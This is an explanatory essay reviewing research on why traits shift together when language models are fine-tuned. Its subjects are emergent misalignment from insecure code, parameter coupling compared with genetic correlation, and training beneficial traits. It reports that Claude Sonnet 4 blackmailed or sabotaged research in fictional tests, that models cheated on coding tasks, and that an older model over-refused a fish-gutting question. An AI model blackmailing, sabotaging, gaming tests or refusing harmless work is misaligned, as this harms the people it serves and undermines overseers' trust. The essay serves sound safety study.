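Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and a malicious character is twice as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code. Ten examples of insecure code multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. If the user asked for insecure code, the two characters are equally likely to supply it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. This would explain why the model trained on requested insecure code did not become misaligned.

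GPT-4o still gave harmless answers most of the time, although thousands of examples should make a malicious character almost certain if fine-tuning literally updates the probabilities of different characters. The two don't necessarily conflict, because a malicious character need not take every opportunity to do harm, and a careless or sarcastic one could write the same code. Marks and colleagues also think that treating fine-tuning as nothing more than this kind of updating goes too far.

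Researchers are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, an unfinished message in the user's voice about a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless task and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the underlying pretrained model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. Fine-tuning had therefore changed what the model wrote for the user as well as for the Assistant.

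### Coupling through shared parameters

Traits could also shift together because all of a model's behavior depends on the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing these numbers to alter one behavior can alter another, even if the two are unrelated in human text.

Let Tᵢ and Tⱼ be a model's scores on two traits, and θ its parameters. The gradient ∇Tᵢ lists how fast Tᵢ changes as each parameter increases. To raise Tᵢ, training moves the parameters a small distance along this gradient:

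Δθ = η∇Tᵢ

Here η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the change in the other trait is approximately its own gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

ΔTⱼ ≈ ∇Tⱼ · Δθ = η∇Tᵢ · ∇Tⱼ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. By the same reasoning, Tᵢ rises by about η∇Tᵢ · ∇Tᵢ. If the two gradients are equally long and the cosine between them is 0.5, trait j rises half as much as trait i. In the breeding example, aggression rose half as much as boldness when their genetic correlation was 0.5.

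The resemblance goes further. If the effects of genes add up and their variants occur independently, the genetic covariance between two traits is:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ vₗ aᵢₗ aⱼₗ

aᵢₗ is the effect of gene l on trait i, aⱼₗ is its effect on trait j, and vₗ measures how much the gene varies in the population. A gene contributes only if it affects both traits, just as a parameter contributes to the dot product only if both scores depend on it, so the dot product is the counterpart of pleiotropy. Linkage disequilibrium has no counterpart in a single model because it is a pattern across many individuals, and a single model has one value for each parameter.

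Selection can use only the genetic differences already in a population, but training can adjust any of a model's parameters. The coupling between traits can also change during training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an Alibaba model on either secure or insecure code. The resulting models first differed in their programming, then in misalignment after about 40 training steps. If the coupling were constant, misalignment should have started to rise as soon as the programming changed.

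For two traits to move together in training, both must depend on many of the same parameters in similar ways. Sharing parameters is not enough to link them strongly, because in a model with a billion parameters, two gradients pointing in random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.00003.

Under the persona selection model, traits might shift together because they occur together in the characters a language model learned from text. They might also shift together because both appear in answers with the same format, or because developers trained them together. The equation holds in each case, so researchers can't use it to choose between these explanations. Biologists face the same difficulty when they find a hormone that affects two behaviors.

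### Separating meaning from shared parameters

The control in which the prompts asked for insecure code comes closest to a direct test of whether meaning matters, because the model learned to produce the same answers in a context that gave them a different meaning. The result is strong evidence that meaning matters, but a model asked for insecure code may already be likely to write it. Training would then change the parameters less, and smaller changes would have smaller side effects. Researchers could rule out this explanation by comparing models whose parameters had moved equally far.

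Marks and colleagues describe two other results that are harder to explain without appealing to meaning. In one, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. The obvious link between the bird names and the state count is the period in which people wrote them. In the other, a model learned from many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training included no examples of German answers.

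An experiment with numbers is more ambiguous. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on its answers, which often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The model became misaligned, most clearly when the questions had the same format as the training data. The numbers' associations could explain this. Another possible explanation is that the numbers came from the same model, so training on them may have moved its parameters toward the state that the evil instruction had produced, whatever the numbers meant. Training an unrelated model on the same numbers would help separate the two explanations.

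Changing the pretraining text should test inheritance from text more directly. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama-3-8B on different kinds of writing, including legal, biomedical and literary texts. They produced 11 variants and gave each a Big Five questionnaire. The variants had different profiles, and the researchers attribute higher extraversion to text with more commands.

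They call this link causal, but texts with more commands also differ in subject and style. With 11 variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be significant. Questionnaire answers also poorly predict what models do. A stronger test would add commands to a text, keep everything else the same, and measure behavior. The study makes it plausible that training text alone can change a model's self-described traits, but it does not show that the traits vary together as they do in people.

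### Attaching an arbitrary trait

A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 shows that training can also link traits that have no obvious connection in text. The researcher first trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on bad financial advice. Attaching it made a model from Alibaba broadly misaligned. The researcher then kept the adapter fixed and trained the rest of the model to express a love of owls with the adapter attached and answer normally without it.

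After removing the adapter, the researcher trained a new one on the bad financial advice. The advice did not mention owls, but the model now named the owl as its favorite animal 91.7% of the time. With adapters trained on two other kinds of harmful advice, the rates were 64.2% and 74.2%. The preference had therefore become linked at least partly to misalignment in general, not only to bad financial advice.

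Human writing rarely portrays villains as owl lovers, so a link between two traits does not have to come from pretraining text. This is compatible with the persona selection model, because the researcher built the link deliberately, possibly by giving the misaligned character a new trait. But it means that a link between two traits in a finished model is weak evidence that they were linked in the text.

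The same researcher also tried to weaken emergent misalignment. Over five rounds, the researcher used a new adapter to make the model misaligned and trained the underlying model to answer questions on other topics as the original would. The table shows how often models with and without this treatment gave harmful answers after training on each kind of bad advice.

| Bad advice used in training | Harmful answers on the same topic | Harmful answers on other topics |
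|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56% → 46% | 26% → 11% |
| Financial | 90.3% → 91.9% | 50.9% → 26% |
| Extreme sports | 89.5% → 90.8% | 21.5% → 8.9% |

Although the treatment used only medical advice, it roughly halved the spread of misalignment from bad financial advice and reduced the spread from bad sports advice even more. The models still learned to give bad advice on those two topics, slightly more often than before. The link between narrow and broad misalignment can therefore be weakened, at least in one fairly small model. The treatment may have had side effects that the researcher did not measure.

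### Training good behavior

If bad traits move together, good ones might too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues looked for this pattern in OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. They compared the models' scores on many tests of alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.107, higher than chance would produce.

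This correlation across models is about half the average of 0.198 in the 2012 animal meta-analysis. It may partly reflect the models' shared ancestry, or developers improving several behaviors over the same period.

In one training experiment, an OpenAI team used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet a chosen standard. In conversations that made up 5% of the training, they rewarded the model for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training. The model rewarded for the traits did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 separate tests, 30 of them by a statistically significant margin, and significantly worse on three.

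In a stricter experiment, the training conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One test used programming tasks that models could pass only by cheating, and the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a version of Betley's questions rose from 0.840 to 0.877, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

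Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the original mix of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they chose, so the conversations alone do not explain the gains. As with insecure code, the result depended on what the training reinforced as well as on the subject matter. But the beneficial traits included honesty, and many of the tests measured some form of dishonesty, so part of the improvement may be a change in one trait that several tests measured.

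The model also refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. Refusals do not explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions that both models had answered. The evidence is also limited because the margins of error come from repeated test questions, not repeated training runs. Breeders would want to see such a result in several independently selected lines before they trusted it.

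### When good behavior fails to spread

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the success of such training depends heavily on the examples. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged research in fictional tests when this helped it reach a goal. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after different kinds of fine-tuning.

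| Training examples | Amount of text, in tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with such reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

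The examples of advice were the least like the test, since a user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. They still worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas similar to those in the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than later models did. A good score on a test that resembles the training is therefore weak evidence that other traits have changed.

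Kutasov's team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This fits the persona selection model, because the training added text about AI characters instead of rewarding particular answers.

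OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations like those the documents described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, documents about well-behaved AI led to about the same scores as documents about misaligned AI.

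Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the later training rewarded harmlessness, which may have helped preserve them. Whether a character learned from documents survives may therefore depend on what the later training rewards, although the experiments also used different models and documents.

Lindsey (2026), one of the three researchers who proposed the persona selection model, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. These results are consistent with the persona selection model, since training examples may be poor evidence of a good character, but they show how hard it is to predict which traits will change together.

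### Training as selective breeding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, compare AI training with natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution favored people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. They argue that a trained AI may likewise end up with goals its developers never intended.

One critic of the book thinks selective breeding is a better comparison. Developers choose the text and rewards that shape a model, much as breeders choose animals' living conditions and which animals reproduce. On this view, judging dogs by how well they pursue reproduction is misleading, because people bred them to behave well around humans. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

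The critic thinks training has two advantages over breeding. It adjusts every parameter in response to each example, while a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear. It can also give a model complex concepts, such as human welfare, that no breeder could put into a dog's genes. But the critic does not regard dogs as proof of safety, because a superintelligent dog might replace humans with owners it liked better.

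The comparison is useful, but the critic says little about the difficulty that breeders choose which trait to select but not which others will change with it. The long dispute over the farm foxes shows that it can be hard even to establish which traits changed. Developers who rewarded insecure code would likewise not have chosen to make a model admire tyrants. The critic does acknowledge that people seldom change character as abruptly as models do in emergent misalignment, and concludes that no analogy can replace experiments on training itself.

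### Would the correlations last in stronger models?

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hopeful reading of emergent misalignment. They accept that if bad behaviors change together, training one good behavior may improve others. They call this a minor piece of good news that could make fairly weak AI more useful, but give two reasons why it is weak evidence about superintelligence.

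First, they doubt that the direction a model has learned for "good" matches what people value. It might give too much weight to social approval, for example. They cite an older Llama model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because it treated the question as unethical. A small mismatch matters more the harder a system pursues the goal. If the learned direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the right one, each unit of movement along it would also move the model 0.44 units perpendicular to the right direction. That might be harmless after a small change but not after a very large one.

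Their second reason is that a model can have a concept of goodness that doesn't govern what it does. Current models switch easily between characters, so Yudkowsky and Soares think the important question is what determines which character appears. Just 120 examples reversed emergent misalignment, which supports their view, because a character that returns so quickly could presumably disappear just as quickly.

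There is some evidence that training can make good behavior harder to undo. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the score on Betley's questions fell by 0.36 in a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, but by 0.08 in the model trained on beneficial traits. The team did not repeat the test with the comparison model that had received ordinary training, so they cannot rule out that any long period of reinforcement learning would have had this effect.

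So far, the links between traits have not generally weakened as models improved. Emergent misalignment was almost absent in the weaker models that Betley's team tested and most common in GPT-4.1, and in most other model families it also becomes more common with size. This counts against the idea that more capable models automatically keep their traits separate. The pattern does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry that a strong link could tie a model's behavior to a flawed idea of what is good.
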